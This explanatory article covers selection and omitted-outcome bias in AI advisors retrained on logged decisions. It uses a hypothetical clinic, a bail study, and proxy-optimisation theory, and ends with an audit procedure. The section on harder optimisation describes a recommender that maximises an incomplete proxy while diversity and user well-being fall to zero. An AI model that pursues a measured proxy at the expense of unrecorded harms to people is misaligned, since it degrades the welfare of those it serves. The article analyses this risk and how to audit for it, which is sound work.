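# Selection bias when AI advisors learn only from logged quantitative outcomes

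## How an advisor learns from logged decisions

An AI advisor is a system that recommends one of several options to a person, or carries out the choice for them. Streaming services use advisors to fill a home page, medical researchers have built them for treatment decisions, and a chat assistant acts as one whenever it produces one of many possible replies. Organisations often improve an advisor by recording what it recommended and what they measured afterwards, then retraining it on that record. The record omits some consequences because they arrive after the retraining, and others because they are never expressed as numbers. If the missing consequences favour one option over another, the record understates that option's value, and the retrained advisor recommends it less often than it should. This is a kind of selection bias, because the error comes from which outcomes entered the data,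 and collecting more of the same data does not reduce it.

### Three advisors

The home page of an audio service is about the simplest case. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a page with one prominent slot, which the advisor fills on each visit with a playlist, a podcast or an audiobook. The measured result is whether the user streamed the item.

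*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines a decision that varies a good deal among intensive-care doctors. In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Patients usually get the drug norepinephrine first, and it is unclear when a doctor should add a second drug, vasopressin. The team used the hospital records of 3,608 patients to train a rule for deciding, hour by hour, whether to start vasopressin. They trained it to maximise a weighted score based on death in hospital and short-term readings, including blood pressure, blood lactate and the norepinephrine dose. They tested the rule on records from other hospitals, not at the bedside.

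Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply and attach a heart, the "Love" reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million logged examples to train a separate model that predicts how likely a reply is to earn a heart. They then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored well on this prediction and on helpfulness and safety.

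### Log, policy and propensity

All three depend on a log, which records the situation, the option chosen and the outcomes that someone measured in each case. For the chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the option is the reply, and the outcome is a heart or no heart.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each option in each situation. It is usually written π(a | x), where x is the situation and a is the option. Both people and software can follow policies. A doctor who starts vasopressin in most patients with very low blood pressure is following one, even if it was never written down. The logging policy is the policy that produced the logged choices. For the vasopressin rule, the logging policy was the habits of the doctors at five California hospitals.

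The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose a given option in a given situation. Suppose a news site has two articles for its top slot. It shows its current best guess 90% of the time and picks between the two at random the other 10%. The best guess then has a propensity of 0.95 and the other article 0.05. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a general system built at Microsoft for decisions of this sort. Each entry in its log records the situation, the option chosen, the measured outcome and the propensity. Analysts can use the propensities to correct for some options having been chosen far more often than others.

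Many logs do not record the probability that the logging policy would choose each action. In *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019) attribute this to engineering complications and to human operators occasionally overwriting the software's choices. When the logging policy is a group of doctors, no probability was ever calculated, so analysts have to estimate it from whatever the records contain. The estimate can be wrong if the records are incomplete. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out that the vasopressin data did not include the antibiotics patients received, their culture results, or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. All of these could have influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival.

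Even a complete and accurate log shows only the outcome of the option that was chosen. A service that showed a reader an article about politics doesn't learn whether the same reader would have clicked on one about sport. By contrast, someone who trains a program to tell dogs from cats can check every possible answer against the true label. According to *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), Spotify's engineers had this problem with their home page, because they could observe results only for the mix of music and podcasts they had shown. They used a week of logged data to judge the alternatives. This is called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new policy would do from a log that a different policy made.

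### One turn of the cycle

Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop of four steps, which in plain words are recommend, record, train and redeploy.

A person brings a situation to the advisor, which picks an option according to its current policy. If the designers want to keep learning about the other options, they have the advisor choose at random in a small share of cases.

The system then records the situation, the option and, ideally, the propensity. The outcome arrives later, often from a separate system, and someone has to match it to the right case. The delay matters because some options produce results sooner than others. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets its clicks quickly and so looks better than it is for a while. To correct for this, they held back every case for the same length of time before passing it on for training. This works well when the slowest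 outcome takes hours or days, but few firms would hold back their data for a year.

In the training step, engineers look for the policy with the highest value, meaning the best average outcome. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, write the standard definition in a form equivalent to this:

V(π) = average over situations x of Σₐ π(a | x) · q(x, a)

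Here q(x, a) is the mean outcome of option a in situation x. Some teams estimate q and recommend the option with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities in π directly. Either way, V includes only the outcome that q averages. If that outcome is clicks, the policy with the highest V is the one that gets the most clicks, and consequences that nobody recorded have zero weight.

Finally, the engineers deploy the new policy. It then becomes the logging policy, and its choices produce the data for the next round, which can start a feedback loop.

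Large platforms retrain their models on new logs about once a day. *GenPage* (2026) reports that Netflix's homepage model starts each day from the previous day's version and trains further on the newest day's data mixed with a sample of older data. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* (2026) trains daily on outcomes from the most recent three days. Its engineers had good reason to keep it current, because when they froze it and tested it on successively later days, its lead over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. But a recommendation made within the last three days cannot yet have a four-week outcome, so a training window chosen for freshness also excludes slow consequences.

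Teams work around outcomes that arrive too late to train on. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the event that matters to the business, such as a purchase or booking, becomes visible only weeks after the message. The team therefore trains on a faster signal and has to check separately whether it agrees with the later outcome. Takehi and colleagues list subscriber retention, long-run investment returns and pupils' school performance after remedial teaching as other outcomes with this problem.

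### Why organisations learn from logs

An organisation could in principle avoid much of this by experimenting, giving people options at random and following them for as long as necessary. But in a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning in healthcare uses existing records because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. The stakes are lower for a streaming service, but a random recommendation may still leave a user with something they enjoy less.

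The other reason to learn from logs is that comparing many policies by experiment takes more data. The ordinary experiment, an A/B test, runs two policies side by side on randomly chosen users, and every further policy needs its own share of users. A log that contains some randomness can be used to evaluate policies that nobody has run, including ones thought of after the log was collected. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a billion policies can be evaluated with the data needed for 21 A/B tests.

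Choosing completely at random would also waste data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a candidate policy that recommends only the ten best. A logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as uniform random choice did from 100,000. It is therefore statistically sound for the logging policy to favour options that already look good, provided "good" is defined correctly.

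Results learned from logs remain hypothetical. Zhao's review states that in healthcare, a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. An estimate from a log also takes the recorded outcome as given, so even careful estimation cannot show whether that outcome was worth having.

### A back-pain clinic

Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, describe a plan for a back pain advisor that supports cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to manage pain. Each week the advisor chooses between a long telephone session with a therapist, a 15-minute one and an automated call, and it learns from the step counts that patients read off a pedometer. The researchers judged the programme by other measures, including how much pain interfered with patients' lives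 after three and six months. According to the University of Michigan's summary of the results, *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, the trial had 278 patients. Pain outcomes in the AI-supported group were as good as under standard therapy at three months, and at six months substantially more of its patients had improved by a clinically important amount. The AI-supported programme used less than half the therapist time.

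An advisor trained on a quick, convenient number can therefore serve people well on slower measures if the options that look best early are also best later. A small example, using an imaginary clinic and invented numbers, shows how that can fail.

The clinic's advisor chooses between an injection and an exercise programme. The clinic can express every consequence in common units of benefit, so that a point of pain relief is worth as much to a patient as a point of physical function. On average the two treatments do this:

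| Consequence | Injection | Exercise | In the log at training time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief at four weeks | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Physical function at one year | 1 | 3 | No, it arrives too late |
| Confidence in managing pain | 0 | 2 | No, nobody records it as a number |
| Total benefit | 7 | 9 | |

Exercise is the better treatment, by 9 to 7. But the log holds only the four-week scores, 6 for the injection and 4 for exercise. An advisor trained on it will recommend the injection, even though every logged score is accurate.

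Pain relief at four weeks is a recorded outcome, a consequence that is in the log as a number at the time of training. The other two are unrecorded outcomes. Function at one year is a late outcome. The clinic could measure it, but it retrains the advisor every few months on recent patients, who have not yet reached one year. Training only on patients treated more than a year ago would include the figure, but the advice would then lag a year behind the clinic's practice. Confidence is a qualitative outcome, one that people know mainly through description or judgement. A physiotherapist may hear about it at every appointment and even write it in the notes, but no column in the log contains it.

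### Untried options and unrecorded outcomes

If the clinic's doctors have sent nearly everyone for the injection, the log contains very few exercise patients, and their average of 4 is based on a handful of people. This second weakness is easy to confuse with the missing outcomes.

Statisticians say a logging policy has full support if it gives every option a probability above zero in every situation. The log contains no evidence about an option in situations where the policy never chooses it, and little where the policy rarely does. Ma and colleagues calculate that an option with a 1% chance of selection has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred cases, which leaves a 37% chance that it never appears. Real logs can be short of evidence about the very decisions a new policy would change. In the outside hospitals' records on which Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their rule,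 doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients, while 87% would have received it under the rule. For at least 56% of all the patients, the records therefore show what happened without a drug they would have received under the rule.

Unrecorded outcomes are a separate problem, which trying the option more often does not solve. Takehi and colleagues use a separate marker in their notation for whether the outcome of a case was observed. Their method assumes that the chance of observing it is between zero and one, so that at least some cases include the outcome that matters and can represent the rest. At the imaginary clinic, that chance is zero for both function and confidence, so there are no such cases.

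If the clinic assigns its next two thousand patients by coin toss, each treatment has a propensity of one half, support is full, and the log yields very precise estimates of 6 for the injection and 4 for exercise. The retrained advisor recommends the injection, on better evidence than before. If the clinic had instead recorded all three outcomes but treated only five people with exercise, its estimate for exercise might have been 5 or 13, but it would have been an estimate of exercise's full value of 9, and more exercise patients would have brought it closer.

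## When missing outcomes change the recommendation

The imaginary clinic's log leads to the wrong treatment, but a missing outcome does not always change the recommendation. Whether it does depends on how the difference between two options in the missing outcome compares with their difference in the recorded one.

### The condition

As before, let q(x, a) be the mean recorded outcome of option a in situation x. Let u(x, a) be its mean unrecorded benefit, in the same units, so that total benefit is q + u. For options A and B in one situation, the two differences are:

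Δq = q(x, A) − q(x, B)

Δu = u(x, A) − u(x, B)

An advisor that learns from the log recommends A when Δq is positive. A is really the better option when Δq + Δu is positive. If the log favours A, the recommendation is therefore wrong exactly when

Δu < −Δq

Missing outcomes change the recommendation when the unrecorded difference has the opposite sign from the recorded difference and is larger in magnitude. At the clinic, with the injection as A and exercise as B, Δq is 6 − 4 = 2. The injection has 1 point of unrecorded benefit and exercise has 5, so Δu is −4. The sum is −2, so patients who get the injection lose an average of 2 points compared with exercise. The two treatments break even when exercise's unrecorded lead is 2 points, so with a lead of 1.5 the injection would have been the right choice.

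The condition applies to each situation separately. Some patients may respond so well to the injection that it leads by 5 recorded points, and an advisor that learned from the same log gives them the right advice. Mistakes happen most easily where the recorded outcomes nearly tie, because a small unrecorded difference is then enough to change which option is best. Long lists of options tend to have near ties at the top, so a service choosing among thousands of items is more exposed to these mistakes than a clinic with two treatments.

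Here is the clinic again, with recorded scores of 6 and 4 throughout and different unrecorded benefits:

| Unrecorded benefit | Injection | Exercise | Total, injection | Total, exercise | Is the log's choice right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | No |
| Equal for both | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| Moves with the recorded score | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Favours exercise slightly | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | Yes |

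If both treatments have the same unrecorded benefit, their ranking doesn't change. If unrecorded benefit rises with the recorded score, the log understates the injection's lead, but the injection is still the better treatment. More generally, if two options differ by Δq in recorded benefit and each extra point comes with k points of unrecorded benefit, the total difference is (1 + k)Δq. This has the same sign as Δq as long as k is above −1, so the recommendation is still right when each extra recorded point comes with a loss of less than one unrecorded point. The back-pain trial by Piette and colleagues, where an advisor that learned from step counts did well on later pain measures, fits this pattern. But a relation that holds on average across a catalogue can still fail for the top two options.

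As in the coin-toss example, more data makes the clinic's mistake more certain. Suppose pain scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5. With ten patients on each treatment, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2.2, and exercise comes out ahead by luck roughly one time in five. With a hundred patients on each, the standard error falls to 0.7, and exercise comes out ahead about two times in a thousand.

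### Four biases that are easy to confuse

The clinic's error is omitted payoff bias, which arises when people optimise or judge a system on only some of the consequences that matter. Other faults in a log can produce similar symptoms and need different repairs. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate several of them with a causal diagram. It distinguishes the outcome people care about, the recorded stand-in for it, the decision, and the information that the human decision-maker had but the model lacked. Applied to the clinic, the main ones look like this:

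| Bias | How it could arise at the clinic | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted payoff bias | The log has pain relief but not function or confidence | Measure or value the missing benefits |
| Selective labels | Only injection patients return for the four-week score | Obtain scores for exercise patients too |
| Label choice bias | The clinic wants pain relief but logs repeat prescriptions | Choose a better measure |
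| Confounding | Doctors send milder cases to exercise and do not log severity | Log severity, or assign treatment at random |

Assigning treatment by coin toss removes the confounding and gives the clinic exercise patients to follow up, although someone still has to collect their scores. Random assignment doesn't fix a badly chosen or missing measure.

Label choice bias can cause serious harm on its own. Guerdan and colleagues cite a health programme in which the choice of label introduced racial disparities in access to care, and they give the cost of a patient's care as an example of a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives arrests, used as a stand-in for offending, as a case where the difference between a stand-in and what it stands for is not random. Analysts often assume that this difference is only random noise, which would average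 out in a large log.

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases in which someone made a certain choice. For example, a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. The core difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection, such as reweighting the log, often fail here even when the log contains everything the experts knew. If every loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant, the log has no repayment data from such applicants to give extra weight to.

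In statistics, selection bias strictly means that an outcome's chance of being in the data depends on the option chosen or on the result. One-year function at the clinic does not meet that definition, because it is missing for every patient, regardless of treatment or result. The selection there is among kinds of consequence, since the clinic logs those that appear quickly and can be counted.

Delay can also produce the strict kind of selection bias. Suppose the clinic logs recovery, and 60% of injection patients recover, all within four weeks. Of the exercise patients, 70% recover, but half of those take more than three months. If the clinic retrains at three months and counts everyone still in pain as a failure, the log shows a recovery rate of 60% for injections and 35% for exercise. Whether a recovery is in the log by then depends on the treatment. This version is easier to correct because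 the missing recoveries are eventually logged, and the clinic can learn how many to expect.

How engineers handle missing outcomes can reverse the direction of a bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, model police officers who search pedestrians they think likely to be carrying contraband, partly because of behaviour that nobody logs. A model trained only on people the police searched overestimates the risk for everyone else. If officers are biased against one group and search nearly all its members, the average risk among those searched is close to the whole group's average, so the model's estimate for that group falls. The model therefore favours the group more as the officers' bias against it grows. If engineers instead count everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing, or train the model to predict the officers' choices, the model can reproduce the officers'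 bias.

### Bail decisions in New York

Selective labels and omitted payoffs both appear in a study of bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge had to either release or jail before trial. They trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only that risk, and the study uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in the New York data. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the working sample, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

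Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers first made a comparison that didn't depend on knowing. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6 percentage points and had 9.9% less crime. The researchers then simulated jailing the defendants the model rated riskiest among those the lenient judges had released. The same amount of extra jailing would have cut crime by 20.1%. The simulation used only defendants who had been released, so the data contained every outcome it needed.

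In a more ambitious simulation, the model ranked all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed. The researchers filled in the jailed defendants' outcomes using those of similar defendants who had been released. Following the model's ranking reduced crime by 24.7% at the judges' release rate or, with crime held constant, lowered the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of about 42%.

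These gains could be overestimated if judges had noticed warning signs that are not in the data. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, 58.3% of the simulated reduction in crime and 44.2% of the simulated reduction in jailing remained. All these figures assume that judges would follow the model's ranking, which only a trial could establish.

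The judges may have been pursuing other goals. A judge can reasonably accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, so a model that beats the judge only on missed court dates may be worse overall. Kleinberg and colleagues called this concern omitted payoff bias and tested for it in several ways.

The researchers found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced rearrests by 11.1%, rearrests for violent crime by 15%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The difference in other crimes therefore had the same sign as the recorded difference. Minority groups made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges and 90.1% under the model. Capping the numbers of Black and Hispanic detainees at the judges' levels removed this small difference and kept almost all of the crime reduction.

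The researchers had no data on jobs or families, which judges might also weigh. For those they relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges moved towards the guidelines, which the researchers took as evidence that the judges had not already been making the best choices by their own standards. This is the weakest of the tests, since judges may follow a guideline because it is official, and a crude tool from another city and decade is only roughly comparable to the New York model.

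The researchers chose bail because the law allows only a few legitimate goals for it. They warned against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse matter but nobody measures them. Most AI advisors' decisions are closer to sentencing in this respect. No statute defines the purpose of a playlist or a chatbot's reply, so designers must list the other goals before they can test any of them.

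### When the advisor optimises harder

The clinic has only two fixed treatments, so its error is limited to 2 points per patient. An advisor that can rearrange a page or word a reply in many ways has more ways to trade one outcome for another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how bad the results can get.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

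By Theorem 1, if this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the final state was the best one for the proxy.

The machine reduces the omitted attributes only because they use up resources and add nothing to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state could still be acceptable if the minimum levels of these attributes are high enough.

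Theorem 2 identifies when the damage has no limit. For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Without the condition, this is not guaranteed. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if attributes have diminishing returns, meaning that each matters less, relative to the resource it uses, as there is more of it.

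Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costlier to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers in the example put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. With floors of zero and invented starting values, one possible path looks like this:

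| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation follows the same pattern, and utility ends below its starting level whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy. A team that checked user well-being early on and concluded that the product had improved overall would have been right, but could not have learned from that check when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further assumptions, people can keep the gains by updating the proxy as conditions change.

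### Whether outcomes really compete

All this depends on the attributes competing for a limited resource. If the recommender had started at 1 on every attribute, with most of the resource unused, the same optimisation would have raised utility from 4 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine can somehow leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy also raises utility.

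In some settings, outcomes clearly compete for limited space or time. A home page has one top slot, a user has one evening, and a therapist who spends an hour with one patient cannot spend it with another. In other settings, the competition is weak or absent. The bail model reduced several kinds of crime at once because the same defendants tended to be at risk of all of them. A better exercise programme might improve pain, function and confidence together, so a clinic that learned only from pain scores would still be right to adopt it.

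Still, recorded and unrecorded outcomes are likely to compete more as an advisor improves. Early rounds of training can pick up changes that help on every measure. Once those run out, further gains on the recorded outcome will probably come at the expense of unrecorded ones, so good results in early rounds are poor evidence about later rounds.

Economists worked on a similar problem in the design of pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers of contracts and AI systems both have to turn what they want into rules that cannot capture all of it. The leading example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

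Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large the bonus should be. If the test measures basic skills without error, and the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose both kinds of work are worth 1. If the teacher drops half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5, and if the teacher drops a full unit, it is zero. But if teaching basic skills makes the other kind of teaching easier, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. As in the clinic example, the total is the recorded gain plus any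 unrecorded change that comes with it, and one needs to find out whether that change is positive or negative.

They also show that paying no bonus can be best. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to the homeowner without some of this unmeasured care. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide it between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all effort into punctuality, so the best contract of the kind they study pays only a fixed wage. This holds even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

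The result does not carry over directly to a trained advisor. It assumes a person who will do decent work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to divide it, whereas an advisor trained only on the log gives unrecorded outcomes no weight. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is probably to leave the choice with a doctor or the user. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. This result transfers more easily. An organisation could confine its advisor to decisions whose main consequences are in the log.

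### Every outcome recorded, with the wrong weights

Even an advisor that measures the missing outcomes needs to know how much each one matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include every attribute and value more of each, but trade them off at different rates from the person. The extension responds to the philosopher Neth's criticism that the earlier model considered too narrow a range of proxies.

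Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. When the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one the person likes least. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and values both. If it gives them the wrong relative weights, the plan it rates best can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

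As Cross and colleagues state explicitly, the theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Unlike an incomplete proxy, a proxy that includes every outcome also guarantees that the system won't miss a chance to improve one outcome without worsening the others.

Suppose the clinic starts recording function and confidence and gives them a weight w, where 1 is their true importance. The injection's apparent lead is then 2 − 4w. If w is below one half, the advisor keeps recommending the injection, even though the log now contains every outcome that matters.

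## Auditing a log for missing outcomes

The clinic example includes the numbers missing from the log. An auditor of a real advisor sees only the recorded gap between two options and has to learn about the unrecorded gap some other way. An audit can do this in five steps and should start with the people affected, because an auditor who starts with the database will find faults only in outcomes that somebody already chose to collect.

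### Step 1: List what people care about

The auditor first lists the consequences of each option that matter to the people affected, then checks which ones are in the log. To make the list, the auditor asks those people and the front-line staff who see them afterwards.

Patients and clinicians can disagree about which outcomes to measure. *Involving patients and clinicians in the development of a randomised clinical trial* reports that this was their biggest disagreement when they advised researchers preparing to compare spinal manual therapy with a nerve root injection. Patients judged a treatment partly by their worst pain, not only by their average pain. A log of average pain scores could therefore undervalue a treatment that mainly prevents bad days.

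Copying the list from published research is risky because studies can also omit outcomes that matter to patients. *Improving Rehabilitation Research to Optimize Care and Outcomes*, which draws on a series of reviews for the World Health Organization, found that trials for chronic low back pain typically measured pain and specific physical limitations, but not whether patients could take part in work, hobbies or community events that mattered to them. According to *Patient education materials for non-specific low back pain and sciatica*, studies of these materials rarely measured patients' confidence in managing pain, one of the two outcomes missing from the imaginary clinic's log.

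Interviews are a better source. In *Patient Experiences of Chronic Low Back Pain*, Seçinti, Klooster and colleagues (2026) combined a literature review with patient interviews to document symptoms and their effects on daily life. They did so partly because the US drug regulator recommends using patients' experience to show that a questionnaire covers the right things.

The list should include harms and other drawbacks, and it should cover every option equally thoroughly, including the one the log favours. An auditor who looks only for unlogged benefits of exercise will probably find some, and may overturn a recommendation that was right.

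### Step 2: Find out who records each outcome, and for whom

For each consequence, the auditor notes whether the log contains it as a number and, if so, who enters the number, how long after the choice they enter it, and for what share of cases under each option.

Suppose the clinic gave injections to 900 patients and prescribed exercise to 100. Injection patients come back at four weeks, when a nurse asks for a pain score, and 90% of them have a score recorded. Exercise patients get a form by email, and 60% return it. Across the whole log, 87% of patients have a score, so the much lower coverage of exercise isn't visible from the overall rate. The scores were also collected differently, and some patients may report more relief to a nurse than on a form.

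The auditor should also compare the people who have recorded outcomes with the people the advisor will serve. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what a model should predict. One was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors, and the model would have to assess everyone who came in. The accuracy figures did not reveal this problem because the evaluation data came from the same selected group of patients as the training data. The data scientist found no workable fix and dropped the project.

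### Step 3: Check whether recording depends on the option or the result

Missing scores do little harm if the patients without them resemble the rest. The auditor therefore looks for reasons why they might differ.

A short follow-up window is one such reason, because it leaves out the successes of slower treatments, as in the earlier recovery example. To detect this, the auditor can take cases old enough to be complete and compare the outcomes recorded by the training date with those recorded now. If one option's results have improved much more than the other's, the window was too short.

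The same comparison can expose pending results that the database stores as zeros. If a column has no separate code for "not yet known", a zero may mean that a treatment failed or that nobody has the result yet. One warning sign is a success rate that falls steadily towards the most recent cases, with no change in practice to explain it.

Dropout is harder to detect because no later entry arrives. The clinic's exercise average of 4 comes from the 60% who returned the form. If the others got only 1 point of relief, the true average is 2.8. If they ignored the form because they had recovered, with 7 points of relief, it is 5.2. The injection's lead could be from 0.8 to 3.2, even before counting any unrecorded outcome. The most direct check is to telephone a random sample of the people who did not reply. If they also average about 4, the recorded gap of 2 stands.

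#### Satisfaction surveys that miss people who left

Dropout can also distort satisfaction surveys. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, a 2023 Apple study, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues calculate that a survey of active users could show 68% satisfaction when the true rate is 60%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied and 400 are not. In the next period, 80% of the satisfied users and 50% of the dissatisfied users return, leaving 480 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied. Another 200 people who had been away return, and if 60% of them are satisfied, they add 120 satisfied users and 80 dissatisfied ones. The company's survey now reaches 600 satisfied users and 280 dissatisfied ones, so 68% of the people surveyed are satisfied.

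If s is the true satisfaction rate and d is the gap in the chance of returning, the calculation simplifies to

surveyed rate = s / (1 − d · (1 − s))

The 30-point gap is an assumption, so the 68% figure is best read as an illustration of the mechanism. To measure the effect of a single bad reply, Xiu and colleagues sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 users and had people judge whether the assistant had helped. They then compared users with similar devices, requests and past activity. The share of users who had returned was at most 3.2 percentage points lower after an unhelpful reply. This difference peaked about a day later and was no longer significant after about a week. With d at 3.2 points, the formula gives a surveyed rate of 61%. Users who are dissatisfied overall probably leave at a higher rate than users who had one bad reply, but the study did not measure by how much.

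For an advisor, the main concern is whether dropout changes the ranking of two options. If d is the same for both, the survey can misstate the gap between them but still ranks them correctly. The order can reverse if one option drives away more of its dissatisfied users. Suppose version A of an assistant satisfies 60% of users and version B satisfies 65%. If d is 30 points for A and zero for B, the survey will show 68% for A and 65% for B. An auditor should therefore ask for each option's return rates as well as its satisfaction scores.

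The kinds of requests in the log also change over time. New users worded their requests in more varied and unusual ways than established users. Over six months, their wording converged on that of established users because some new users adapted and others left. Reviewers judged the reply unhelpful for about 20% of unusually worded requests and 7% of ordinary ones, so the requests that the assistant handles worst gradually disappear from the log. Xiu and colleagues recommend drawing survey samples from a fuller list of users, not just currently active ones, and including unusual requests and new users' exploratory requests in test data.

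### Step 4: Ask whether each number measures what people want

An outcome can be logged for every case and still be a stand-in for something else, as medical spending is for medical need. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version in which designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data contain only behaviour. They have to infer the mental state from the behaviour, which the paper calls "inversion".

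Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what a household eats and reorders it. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has always limited how many they eat by buying only a few small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, and the owner eats far more than they want to. More data would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat, but would not reveal that the owner wants to eat less.

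Clicks raise the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues report an audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts lower when the friend was of a different race from the user, and in India, when the friend was of a different religion. Yet users said they wanted to see posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. The audit did not find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the news-feed bias to automatic behaviour, but the two features differ in other ways too. A laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias is better evidence for their explanation.

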